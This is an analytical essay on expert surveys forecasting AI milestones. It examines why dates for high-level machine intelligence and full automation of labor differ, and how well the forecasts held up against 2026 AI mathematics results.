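The survey is large enough for such tests. Its organizers detected a 38-year change in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023, even though only 202 people had answered the question in 2022. If they split a group the size of 2023's 774 people in half and showed each half a different order, they could expect to detect an effect of several decades, which is the size at issue.

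*high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* recommends asking some people both questions. This would need more care, because the first answer could anchor the second and some people would make the two dates match to look consistent. The organizers could reduce both problems by varying which question comes first and asking anyone who leaves a large gap to explain it. The paper also proposes checking whether people who saw harder example tasks gave later dates for HLMI. That check assumes people saw the tasks before the HLMI question, but in the 2022 questionnaire the tasks come afterwards, so it would require a new survey with the order reversed.

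Changing the order of the questions would not settle which date is more accurate. If the HLMI date moved to 2100 when respondents read about surgeons first, the list might have misled them or reminded them of difficult work they had overlooked. Their explanations would help to decide which. Respondents can already leave optional comments after each group of questions on how they interpreted the questions and what they considered, and comments from the FAOL group could show whether people were thinking about coordination, robots, employers or disasters.

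None of the three published ESPAI surveys included these experiments. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year to track changes in opinion, and each respondent has answered either the HLMI question or the series about jobs, whose questions always came in the same order. But surveying earlier respondents again is feasible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) recontacted people from the 2016 survey in 2019 and repeated the HLMI question. AI Impacts could recontact people who have answered about FAOL and ask them about HLMI.

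## How averaging and "never" answers change the size of the gap

The headline dates, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), come from average curves, so the calculation could have produced some of the gap between them. Some respondents write that machines will never do every job, and the organizers have to turn that answer into a number. Averaging also lets a group of very doubtful respondents delay the combined date. Neither effect explains much of the gap at the 50% point, although averaging has an enormous effect on the later part of the FAOL forecast.

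### How "never" becomes a number

In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents enter a number of years, but a few enter "never" or "infinity" instead. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues counted these answers as 100,000,000 years. Their appendix is less clear about 2022. One part gives a different rule for that year, which replaces "never" with the largest number of years any other respondent entered, while another part gives 100,000,000 without distinguishing between the two surveys.

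They report that the exact value made no difference to their analysis. Whether a curve reaches 50% after a million years or 100 million, it stays practically at zero for the next few centuries, so the respondent adds almost nothing to the average in 2116.

Very few people answered "never", judging by the raw means Adamczewski published. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Slightly under 400 people answered in this form, so each "never" adds roughly 250,000 years to the mean, and 784,000 corresponds to three such answers. The same calculation gives two "never" answers for a 10% chance and four for a 90% chance. For HLMI, it gives none at 10% or 50% and four at 90%, out of 875 people. Three "never" answers among the 774 people who dated FAOL could delay its 50% date by perhaps a year.

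People can't answer "never" in the fixed-years framing. The closest answer is a 0% chance for all three periods, and such zeros are much more common than "never" answers. At least 15% of the people asked about FAOL in this framing gave it no chance within 50 years. Some may have meant never and others only that 2073 is too soon, but the zeros don't distinguish the two, because any curve that stays flat for 50 years fits them perfectly. Most of the extreme doubt therefore enters the average through these answers, which the rule for "never" doesn't affect.

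### How doubters delay an average

Suppose 30% of respondents think FAOL has practically no chance of arriving for centuries. The average reaches 50% only when the other 70% of respondents give it an average probability p such that

0.7 × p = 0.5, or p ≈ 71%.

If each of the others expects a constant yearly chance of arrival and gives even odds within 30 years, they reach 71% after 54 years. The doubters have added 24 years to the 50% date. Their effect is smaller early on and much larger later:

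| Average probability | Date without doubters | Date if 30% are doubters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 30 years | 54 years |
| 80% | 70 years | Not until the doubters' own curves rise |

The average can't reach 80% in this example because the others can contribute at most 70%, even if they are all certain. The real FAOL forecast behaves similarly, reaching 80% only in the year 2843 with the organizers' method.

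However, doubters alone can't explain the gap. If the FAOL group agreed with the HLMI group except for some people who think full automation will never be possible, those doubters would have to make up three-eighths of the FAOL group to account for the 2110 forecasts, which are about 50% for FAOL and 80% for HLMI. The FAOL forecast for 2047, when HLMI is at 50%, would then be 31%, but it is about 17%. The rest of the FAOL group must also have expected full automation later than the HLMI group did.

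### What happens with other methods

In his 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski changed the organizers' methods to see which choices mattered. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts recommended his report and released his code, which it plans to use for future surveys.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and some of the fits are poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The fitting program allows this because it measures error only as the difference in probability, which here is about ten percentage points. But the respondent's odds were 9 to 1, and the curve's are several thousand to 1.

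Adamczewski tried another measure of error, other standard families of curves, and curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three points. The combined forecasts hardly changed. He writes that he doesn't fully understand why, but most of the original fits were acceptable. The worst of the fixed-probabilities fits also missed the 10% or 90% answer but never the 50% answer, which would help keep the 50% date stable.

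Even with a better fit, finding the year when FAOL reaches 50% requires extrapolation. The median fixed-years answers for FAOL were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. A gamma curve that fits these answers closely reaches 50% after almost 160 years, but a curve that reaches 50% after about 120 years is still within one percentage point of all three answers.

The choice between the mean and the median matters much more. To get the median forecast, Adamczewski lines up everyone's probabilities for a given year and takes the middle one. A doubter counts as one person below the middle, no matter how low their probability is. In the example above, the median reaches 50% after 30 years, just as it would without the doubters.

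For HLMI, FAOL and all four named jobs, the median forecast is lower than the mean at first and higher later. A few optimists raise the mean in the early years, and a few doubters lower it in the later ones. The median forecast therefore rises over a narrower range of dates.

The FAOL answers are especially divided. For 2040 and 2060, Adamczewski found that a large majority gave very low probabilities while a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the curves form two big clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. By 2500, most respondents are close to certain, but a substantial group remains doubtful. The HLMI curves never split into two clusters.

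So the 2116 date reflects something close to an even split between respondents who are nearly sure that full automation will have happened by then and those who are nearly sure that it won't have. The typical respondent does not give it a 50% chance by that date. Some of this split probably comes from the form of the question. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median respondent gave FAOL an even chance within 70 years, while the curve that closely fits the median fixed-years answers reaches only about 20% by 2100.

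The two clusters also help explain why the mean and the median give similar 50% dates. When the clusters are about equal in size, the mean is about 50%, and the middle respondent is on the border between them. Adamczewski notes that, for HLMI and FAOL separately, his preferred method gives a 50% year "very similar" to the original one. Changing the method therefore changes the gap at 50% little and mainly moves the dates for low and high probabilities.

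He gives these dates for the original forecasts and for his own, which combines the answers to both questions:

| Forecast | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged | Median, exact-fit curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table lists 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, but he also quotes the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published and doesn't explain the difference. The average curve rises so slowly at that point that a small change in the calculation could move the date by several years.

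Under the original method, the gap between HLMI and FAOL is 20 years at the 20% point, 63 at the 50% point and 733 at the 80% point. The 733-year gap mostly reflects how many respondents remain doubtful and how their curves extend into centuries the survey didn't ask about. It is very little evidence of when respondents expect the final jobs to be automated.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mean. He chose the median partly because the alternatives failed. Averaging the years doesn't work, because a few answers of 100 million years overwhelm the rest. Some forecasting researchers recommend the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme predictions. Forecasts of 1% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of about 3.2%. If the first forecast drops to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls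 to about 1%.

That is reasonable if people who answer 0.1% have good grounds for it, but not if they are overconfident. It fails when anyone answers exactly 0%, because that one answer makes the combined forecast 0%, whatever everyone else thinks. Many ESPAI respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%.

### The gap in the raw answers

The simplest check is to skip the curves and compare the middle answers to each question. These are the medians from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

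| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years to a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years to a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years to a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The gap between HLMI and FAOL remains without any averaging or curve fitting, so it must come from respondents' answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, it is 50 years at the 50% point. In the fixed-years framing, respondents gave FAOL one-fifth of the probability they gave HLMI, even though the FAOL question allowed ten more years.

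The 69-year figure combines both framings, but the 50-year figure comes from only one, so we can't attribute the 19-year difference between them to statistics.

The two groups' answers overlap. About 15% of those asked about FAOL gave it an even chance within 20 years, which was the median answer for HLMI. About 15% of those asked about HLMI thought it would take at least 50 years to reach an even chance.

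In the raw medians, the wait for FAOL is 8 times as long as the wait for HLMI at the 10% point, 3.5 times as long at 50% and twice as long at 90%. In the aggregate forecasts, it is between three and four times as long at both 10% and 50%. The aggregate differs because a few FAOL respondents expect full automation soon, which brings its 10% date forward to 2037, although the median respondent put that date 40 years away.

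This matters for the idea that FAOL comes late because many separate jobs must all be automated. In the earlier example of ten independent jobs, the wait for all ten was 15 times as long as the wait for one at the 10% point, about 4 times as long at the 50% point, and twice as long at the 90% point. The raw medians follow this falling ratio much better than the aggregate forecasts do, which weakens one objection to the idea. They don't confirm it, because a respondent who simply added 35 to 50 years to the HLMI date would give much the same answers.

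### Whether to merge the two questions

Adamczewski's 50% date of 2073 comes from pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers before taking the median. About 69% of the answers were to the HLMI question, so he resampled the FAOL answers to give both wordings equal weight. Without that step, the merged date would have been earlier.

His main argument is that readers will remember only one number whatever the organizers publish, and that, given two, they will tend to choose the one that fits what they already believe.

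His comparison with the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which the organizers already combine, is less convincing. Those questions are certainly about the same event, but "every task" and "every occupation" may not be. 2073 is a reasonable compromise between two flawed measurements if they are the same event, but otherwise it averages the dates of two different events and estimates neither.

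Merging also hides the inconsistency in experts' answers across framings, which AI Impacts' FAQ lists first among the survey's most serious limitations. The inconsistency is obvious when 2047 appears next to 2116, but the merged forecast runs from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103, which looks like moderate uncertainty about a single event.

Adamczewski partly deals with this by showing how much individual forecasts vary. The middle half of respondents gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He is far more confident about showing this range than about merging the questions, and he wants the separate results to stay available. But a reader can't tell from the range how much of the disagreement comes from asking about jobs instead of tasks.

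The separate dates can get lost when other people cite the results. In January 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong quoted Adamczewski's merged forecast and offered a $10,000 bet to people who expected advanced AI much sooner than the median expert. The post included his range of individual forecasts, but its text gave neither the 2047 date for tasks nor the 2116 date for jobs. Someone deciding whether to take the bet would have wanted to know that the experts asked about tasks gave much earlier dates than those asked about jobs.

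A planner who needs a single date and has no opinion about what causes the gap is better off using the merged forecast than picking one question arbitrarily. The merged forecast does not help explain why the last occupations seem so far away, because merging removes the gap.

### Which date people quote

Adamczewski counted articles among the first 20 that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and thirteen gave neither.

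Seven articles are too few to estimate how common the habit is, and they don't show that anyone chose the earlier date to make a point. HLMI comes first in the paper and is based on more answers. Grace and colleagues also compare their results with four other judgment-based forecasts, whose median dates originally ranged from 2039 to 2060. The HLMI date of 2047 falls within that range, while the FAOL date is more than half a century later than any of them, so an author looking for a typical expert forecast could easily treat FAOL as an outlier.

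The organizers disclosed the gap. Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract, and AI Impacts pointed out in a January 2024 summary of the results that the two questions "got very different answers". However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* wrongly describes FAOL as a forecast about deployment, so its readers see both dates but have no reason to suspect that they conflict.

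## Whether experts date most work and all work differently

If a few very hard tasks account for most of the delay before full automation, experts should expect machines to do 90% of work long before they can do all of it. Two surveys from 2018 and 2019 asked about shares of tasks rather than particular jobs, and their results support different conclusions. Experts who estimated when machines could do 90% and 99% of tasks put the two dates 25 years apart. But those who gave a date only for "more than 90%" of tasks chose almost the same year that others had given for every task.

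### When the same people date 90% and 99%

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI, two mainstream AI conferences in Stockholm, and at a conference in Prague on human-level AI. Of the 406 people who gave an email address, 164 completed their survey, including 45 from the Prague conference.

Respondents considered all the tasks that people are currently paid to do. The organizers distinguished tasks from jobs, explaining that AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. A task counted once AI could do it at least as well as a typical person, regardless of cost.

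The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Individual answers covered the whole range of possible percentages, so the medians hide a great deal of disagreement. Respondents then estimated when a collection of specialized AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
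|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 |

In the table, the last nine percentage points are forecast to take as long as the first 90. Going from 50% to 90% of tasks takes 15 years, or about four and a half months per percentage point, while going from 90% to 99% takes 25 years, or almost three years per point. Because the same people gave both dates, this is the most direct sign in any of the surveys that experts expect a small share of tasks to be much harder to automate than the rest.

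Steady progress would produce the same long tail, though, even without a special barrier near the end. The share of tasks that machines can't do falls from 50% to 10% in 15 years, and from 10% to 1% in the next 25, so it shrinks by about a tenth each year in both periods. At that rate, each further tenfold reduction takes another 25 years.

Continuing that pattern gives a rough idea of when the last task would go. If machines can't do a tenth of tasks after 25 years and a hundredth after 50, the number left after t years, out of N tasks, is

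N × 10^(−t/25),

which falls to one when t = 25 × log₁₀ N. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which workers rate AI's answers to realistic examples of their own work, researchers used 11,536 tasks from the O*NET database. With that many tasks, only one would be left after about 102 years, in 2120.

That result is close to 2116, the ESPAI date for full automation of labor (FAOL), but the match is probably luck, because the result depends on how many tasks the database divides work into. With 1,000 tasks it would be 75 years, and with 100,000 it would be 125. The respondents also weren't asked about anything beyond 99%. Still, the calculation shows that one person could, without contradiction, expect machines to do 90% of tasks within 25 years and the last task in about a century.

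Some respondents expected the last tasks to take even longer, but the medians exclude their answers. Fifteen people answered more than 5,000 years to at least one question about 99% of tasks, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted as "never" and dropped. Six of them also did so for 90% of tasks, but the other nine gave usable dates for 90% while treating 99% as practically out of reach. Including them would barely change the median, since they were about one in eighteen of those who completed the survey.

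Optimists and pessimists seem to have agreed on how much longer nearly all tasks would take to automate than most tasks, relative to the total wait. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), the journal version of the survey, reports that attendees of the human-level AI conference expected machines to do 90% of tasks in 15 years. After adjusting for role, region and gender, the regressions in the earlier version imply that these attendees expected waits about half as long as other respondents did, both for 90% of tasks and for 99%. They still expected reaching 99% to take about twice as long as reaching 90%.

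### How the questions may have stretched the tail

Respondents saw the thresholds on successive pages, rising from 50% to 99%, and anyone answering consistently had to date 99% no earlier than 90%. They could also tell from the page order that the organizers were interested in the difference. A respondent with no particular view about the hardest tasks might still have felt that a higher percentage called for a clearly later date.

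The size of the difference may partly reflect a preference for round numbers. The median answers were 10, 25 and 50 years for 90% of tasks, and 25, 50 and 99 years for 99%. The typical respondent seems to have moved up one step on a scale of familiar numbers (10, 25, 50, 100) each time the question got harder. If so, the answers are better evidence that experts expect a delay between 90% and 99% than that they expect it to last 25 years.

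The answers about more general AI are another reason for caution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single, broadly capable system would be able to do 90% and 99% of tasks. The median answers were 32.5 and 50 years, a gap of 17.5 years, compared with 25 for many specialized systems. Respondents thought one system would take longer than many specialized ones to reach 90%, but gave the same date for both at 99%. They may have believed that the hardest tasks require general ability anyway, or they may have found 50 years a natural answer in both cases.

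### When different people date "almost all" and "every"

In September and October 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress*. They obtained usable forecasts of human-level machine intelligence from 289 people. (A technical error meant that some received a corrected version of the survey in March 2020.)

The organizers told these respondents that human-level machine intelligence arrives when machines collectively outperform the median paid worker at almost all (more than 90%) of the economically relevant tasks, which they defined as those in O*NET. If O*NET contained only the 11,536 tasks used in the 2026 study, machines could fail at 1,153 of them, possibly including everything a surgeon does, and still meet this definition.

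This is a much easier milestone than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task. To compare the two, Zhang and colleagues reanalyzed the 2016 ESPAI answers with their own method, which takes the median of each of the gamma curves' two parameters instead of averaging the curves' probabilities. This moved the 2016 survey's HLMI date slightly, from 2061 to 2058.

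The researchers also repeated the original question about every task to people from the 2016 survey, and 49 gave answers that could be matched to their earlier ones.

| Respondents | Year asked | What machines must be able to do | Date of a 50% chance | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 sample | 2016 | Every task | 2058 | 42 years |
| New sample | 2019 | More than 90% of tasks | 2060 | 41 years |
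| 49 people from 2016 | 2019 | Every task | 2076 | 57 years |

Lowering the threshold from all tasks to 90% of tasks shortened the predicted wait by only a year. The other dates also changed little, with a 10% chance by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2107 in the new sample, compared with 2032 and 2106 in the 2016 sample.

If the last tenth of tasks took as long to automate as the first nine-tenths, people asked about 90% should have given a wait of about 21 years instead of 41. A difference that large would probably have been visible. In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues detected a framing effect of similar size. Waits were about 57% as long in the fixed-probabilities framing as in the fixed-years framing. (Their text says "57% shorter", but the regression coefficient of −0.57 implies 43% shorter.)

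### How far the comparison can be trusted

The two samples are fairly similar, since both consisted of authors from the same two conferences, three years apart. But the organizers changed the definition by lowering the threshold, dropping the requirement that machines be cheaper, and comparing machines with the median worker. Each change should have made the predicted date earlier.

Other changes could have pushed the forecast date back. The new definition left out the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Mentioning O*NET may also have reminded people of work such as plumbing and nursing, which they might not have considered when they read "every task". It would be quite a coincidence if these changes almost exactly cancelled the effect of the lower threshold, but it is consistent with the data.

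In 2019, the 49 recontacted people expected every task to be automated by 2076, 16 years later than that year's new sample expected for 90% of tasks. This seemingly modest gap is an imperfect measure of how much longer experts expect the last 10% of tasks to take, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two questions and the recontacted group was already more cautious than average. In 2016, its date was 2062, compared with 2058 for the whole sample, which accounts for about four of the 16 years.

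The remaining difference is based on very few people. Among the 27 in the fixed-probabilities framing, the median predicted wait for HLMI fell from 47 years in 2016 to 40 in 2019. The later date came from the 22 people in the fixed-years framing, whose median estimate of the chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant change for the group as a whole.

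The surveys also seem to disagree about the 90% threshold itself, which is 25 years away in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey and 41 in the 2019 survey. Most of this gap may come from how the questions were framed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the fixed-probabilities framing, which produces earlier dates, for all their questions, while the 2019 organizers used it for only part of their sample. If the 41-year figure lies midway, in proportional terms, between the two framings, the fixed-probabilities answers alone would give about 31 years. The optimists from the human-level AI conference could explain much of the remaining gap.

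The two surveys may therefore agree about when machines will do 90% of tasks. They disagree about how much longer the rest will take.

### Why the threshold may go unnoticed

People often ignore the size of a quantity when they have nothing to compare it with. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone who saw all three bird counts would surely have offered more for the largest.

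The AI surveys differ in the same way. In 2018, each respondent saw 50%, 90% and 99% in turn, so the difference was hard to miss. In 2016 and 2019, each respondent saw only one definition, and those who saw "every task" and those who saw "more than 90% of all tasks" may both have taken it to mean AI about as capable as a person.

Other results from 2019 fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's dates for human-level machine intelligence and their dates for specific milestones, such as folding laundry or proving theorems. If respondents had based the first date on the tasks they thought would take longest, those who expected slower progress on individual tasks should also have given later dates for human-level machine intelligence.

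Experts' dates for most individual milestones also moved earlier between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, while their date for human-level machine intelligence stayed at about 2060. Respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 question was stricter, requiring that someone had publicly achieved the milestone. The date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition moved 29 years earlier, and the date for writing a bestseller moved almost 25 years earlier.

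This gives some support to the view that HLMI and FAOL dates differ because a small share of work is much harder to automate than the rest. That explanation works only if people overlook the hardest work when they answer about "every task". If they read "every" as "almost every", their HLMI date is in effect a date for most work, while the FAOL date, given just after thinking about surgeons and AI researchers, also covers the hardest work.

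But if respondents ignore the threshold altogether, the HLMI date isn't a considered estimate for 90% of tasks either. It may be a general guess about when AI will become very powerful. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to give a date for 90%, 99% or 100% of the same list of tasks, and ask another group for all three dates. If only the last group gave widely spaced dates, the long gap between most and all tasks would depend on seeing the thresholds side by side.

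### What these dates could add to forecasts based on computing power

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AI will need rather than ask for dates. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and would take organizations less than a year.

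The model measures progress in effective compute, which Davidson calculates by multiplying the dollars spent on the largest AI training run, the computation each dollar buys, and the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms make training twice as efficient, effective compute doubles even though the hardware hasn't changed.

The key quantity is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with anything from one to eight considered plausible. The evidence comes from machine learning and biology:

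- **Limits of current AI.** Davidson's central estimate is that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He thinks 10²⁷ would not be enough for 20% of tasks, so the gap must be less than nine orders of magnitude.
- **Earlier language models.** OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would be about five orders of magnitude.
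- **Brain size.** Data on people suggest that a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points. Extended very far, this means 120 points for a brain ten times as large. A model ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be about two orders of magnitude.
- **Long tasks.** If AI can learn 20% of tasks from examples that take seconds, but needs examples that take a month for the rest, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude.
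- **Partial automation.** Firms may find it so awkward to automate part of a job that AI must be nearly able to do the whole job before it is useful. That would make the gap smaller.

Davidson calls this evidence weak, and none of it comes from asking experts how much harder the last tasks are. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the draft report, he says the main reason to expect a large gap is that AI may be far better suited to some tasks than others. It does well where data are plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. Survey answers about 50%, 90% and 99% of tasks could in principle help measure how much tasks differ in difficulty.

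The surveys give the gap in years, however, and converting it requires a growth rate:

gap in orders of magnitude = years × orders of magnitude gained per year.

Davidson uses this relationship in the other direction. In a simple version of the model, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four takes eight years to cross. (The full model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gives five years for the same gap.)

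The table applies several growth rates to the 2018 survey. Respondents thought AI could already do about 20% of tasks and expected it to take 50 years to reach 99%. They expected the last part, from 90% to 99%, to take 25 of those years.

| Assumed growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Gap from 90% to 99% of tasks | Gap from 20% to 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 0.08 | 2 | 4 |
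| About threefold a year (Davidson's average) | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Fivefold a year | 0.7 | 17.5 | 35 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 1.03 | 26 | 52 |

The same survey answers can therefore imply a gap of either four or 52 orders of magnitude, depending on how fast effective compute is assumed to grow. The respondents would agree with Davidson's estimate only if they expected effective compute to grow by 20% a year for half a century. In the summary, Davidson expects it to grow more than fivefold a year during the period in question.

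None of these surveys included a question about how fast effective compute would grow over the decades between the two milestones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest. They showed respondents an OpenAI chart in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months, and asked how likely this was to continue. The combined forecast gave it a better than 75% chance of lasting ten years. That would increase training compute by about ten orders of magnitude, before counting any improvement in algorithms. Over the same period, the respondents expected AI to go from 21.5% of tasks to 60%. Either they evidently had a much larger compute gap in mind than Davidson does, or they hadn't connected the two answers.

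The percentages also measure different things. The 2018 respondents expected AI to be able to do 40% of tasks by 2023. In 2023, Davidson put the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate at less than 1%, because the market for AI was small. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value, counts only those that would be profitable to automate, and leaves out physical work. The survey's respondents only had to consider whether AI could do the task.

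The relative lengths of the periods are more useful than the years themselves. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, whatever that rate is, the step from 90% to 99% of tasks takes half of the total compute gap because it takes half of the time. With Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude, it would take about 0.8 orders of magnitude to reach 50% of tasks, another 1.2 to reach 90%, and 2 more to reach 99%. If AI speeds up its own development, as Davidson expects, each later year adds more compute, so the last step takes an even larger share of the gap.

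Even this use assumes that experts think more compute would solve the problem. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited computing power, 51% said that progress would at least double, while nearly half expected a smaller effect. For those who expected a smaller effect, the wait between 90% and 99% of tasks must mostly reflect something other than a shortage of compute, such as missing ideas or data, so it can't be converted into a compute gap at any growth rate.

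## How the expected order has held up since 2023

Respondents to the 2023 survey expected solving a long-unsolved mathematical problem to take AI the longest of the 39 tasks. An OpenAI system solved one in September 2026, less than three years after the survey and about 24 years ahead of the forecast. Respondents had expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it solved such a problem, but electricians still do that work. The two jobs they expected to be automated last, surgeon and AI researcher, still need people, although AI now does parts of both.

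| Task or job | Date of a 50% chance, 2023 survey | What machines have done since, or could already do |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics | 2050 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Produced hundreds of significant results in October 2026, most from a single prompt |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 2042 | Designed experiments more efficiently than experts, and wrote a paper that passed review at a workshop |
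| Wire a new house | 2040 | Single steps on building sites, such as drilling holes |
| Truck driver | About 2035 | Drove freight between two Texas cities |
| Surgeon | After 2053 | One stage of an operation on pig organs, and bone cutting on patients |
| AI researcher | Between surgeon and 2116 | Much of the coding and experimental work |

### A famous problem solved from a list

The survey's mathematics task requires AI, given a list of famous open problems, to solve one without further human input. OpenAI ran a test close to this one. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had an unreleased model attempt all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, one of its researchers.

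The model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down when the flow starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that they can. The question had been open for about 90 years.

The search ran for 88 hours, starting with about 100 AI agents and growing to as many as 10,000 at once, and used millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The survey question is only whether one of the best-resourced labs could do the task, so the cost doesn't disqualify the result.

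*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarizes how the search worked. Groups of agents tried different versions of the problem and built on an intermediate result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI's Codex software passed insights between the groups. People designed this process and chose the list of problems, but AI carried out the steps Shepherd describes.

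Some human mathematics may have reached the model indirectly. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see this work before it was public, but according to The Pioneer, the company accepts that anonymized records of how the two used its software may have been used to improve its models. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, also quotes OpenAI as saying that it started its work after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been resolved.

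Neither point changes the result much for the survey's purposes, because a rumor does not contain a proof and all AI models learn from human work.

### How much a mathematician contributed to the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the more famous problem, but its proof fits the survey's wording less well. It is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's Claude.

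The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier. Several separate programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

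*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account, which credits both Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge had the two of them work on combining two quite different ideas, which they had studied in a simplified setting, and then found the right setting for applying them to the real problem. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude contributed dozens of surprising steps, including the length of a chain of mathematical transformations on which the argument depends.

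So a specialist chose the approach, and Claude did most of the hardest work that followed. This falls far short of the survey's condition of no further human input. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that describes months of repeated, expert-guided work.

An earlier attempt suggests that the guidance may have mattered. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a new result about a related question. Scientific American, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, wrote that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Three months later there was a proof, but guidance was not the only change. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so the pair also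 had new mathematics to build on.

### Whether AI proves theorems routinely

For publishable theorems, the survey requires AI to work "routinely and autonomously", so one spectacular proof would not be enough.

AI proofs have become routine. Torres cites *Quanta*'s count of 377 results in a single OpenAI release in October 2026, most of them from one prompt each. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706 significant results in that release. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture about computational difficulty within a few hours of each other. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts had seen that conjecture as a step toward resolving P versus NP, which remains open.

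There is less evidence that AI can choose good theorems to prove. One example is Claude's by-product from the summer, which nobody had asked for. Claude also offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which two of Anthropic's mathematicians did. One case doesn't show that AI can routinely choose good theorems, but AI has met most of this task's requirements about nineteen years before the forecast date.

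### How surprising the mathematics should be

A forecast of 2050 does not mean that respondents ruled out 2026. Suppose the combined forecast gave the event the same chance of happening in every year. A 50% chance within 27 years then implies a chance within the first three years of

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%.

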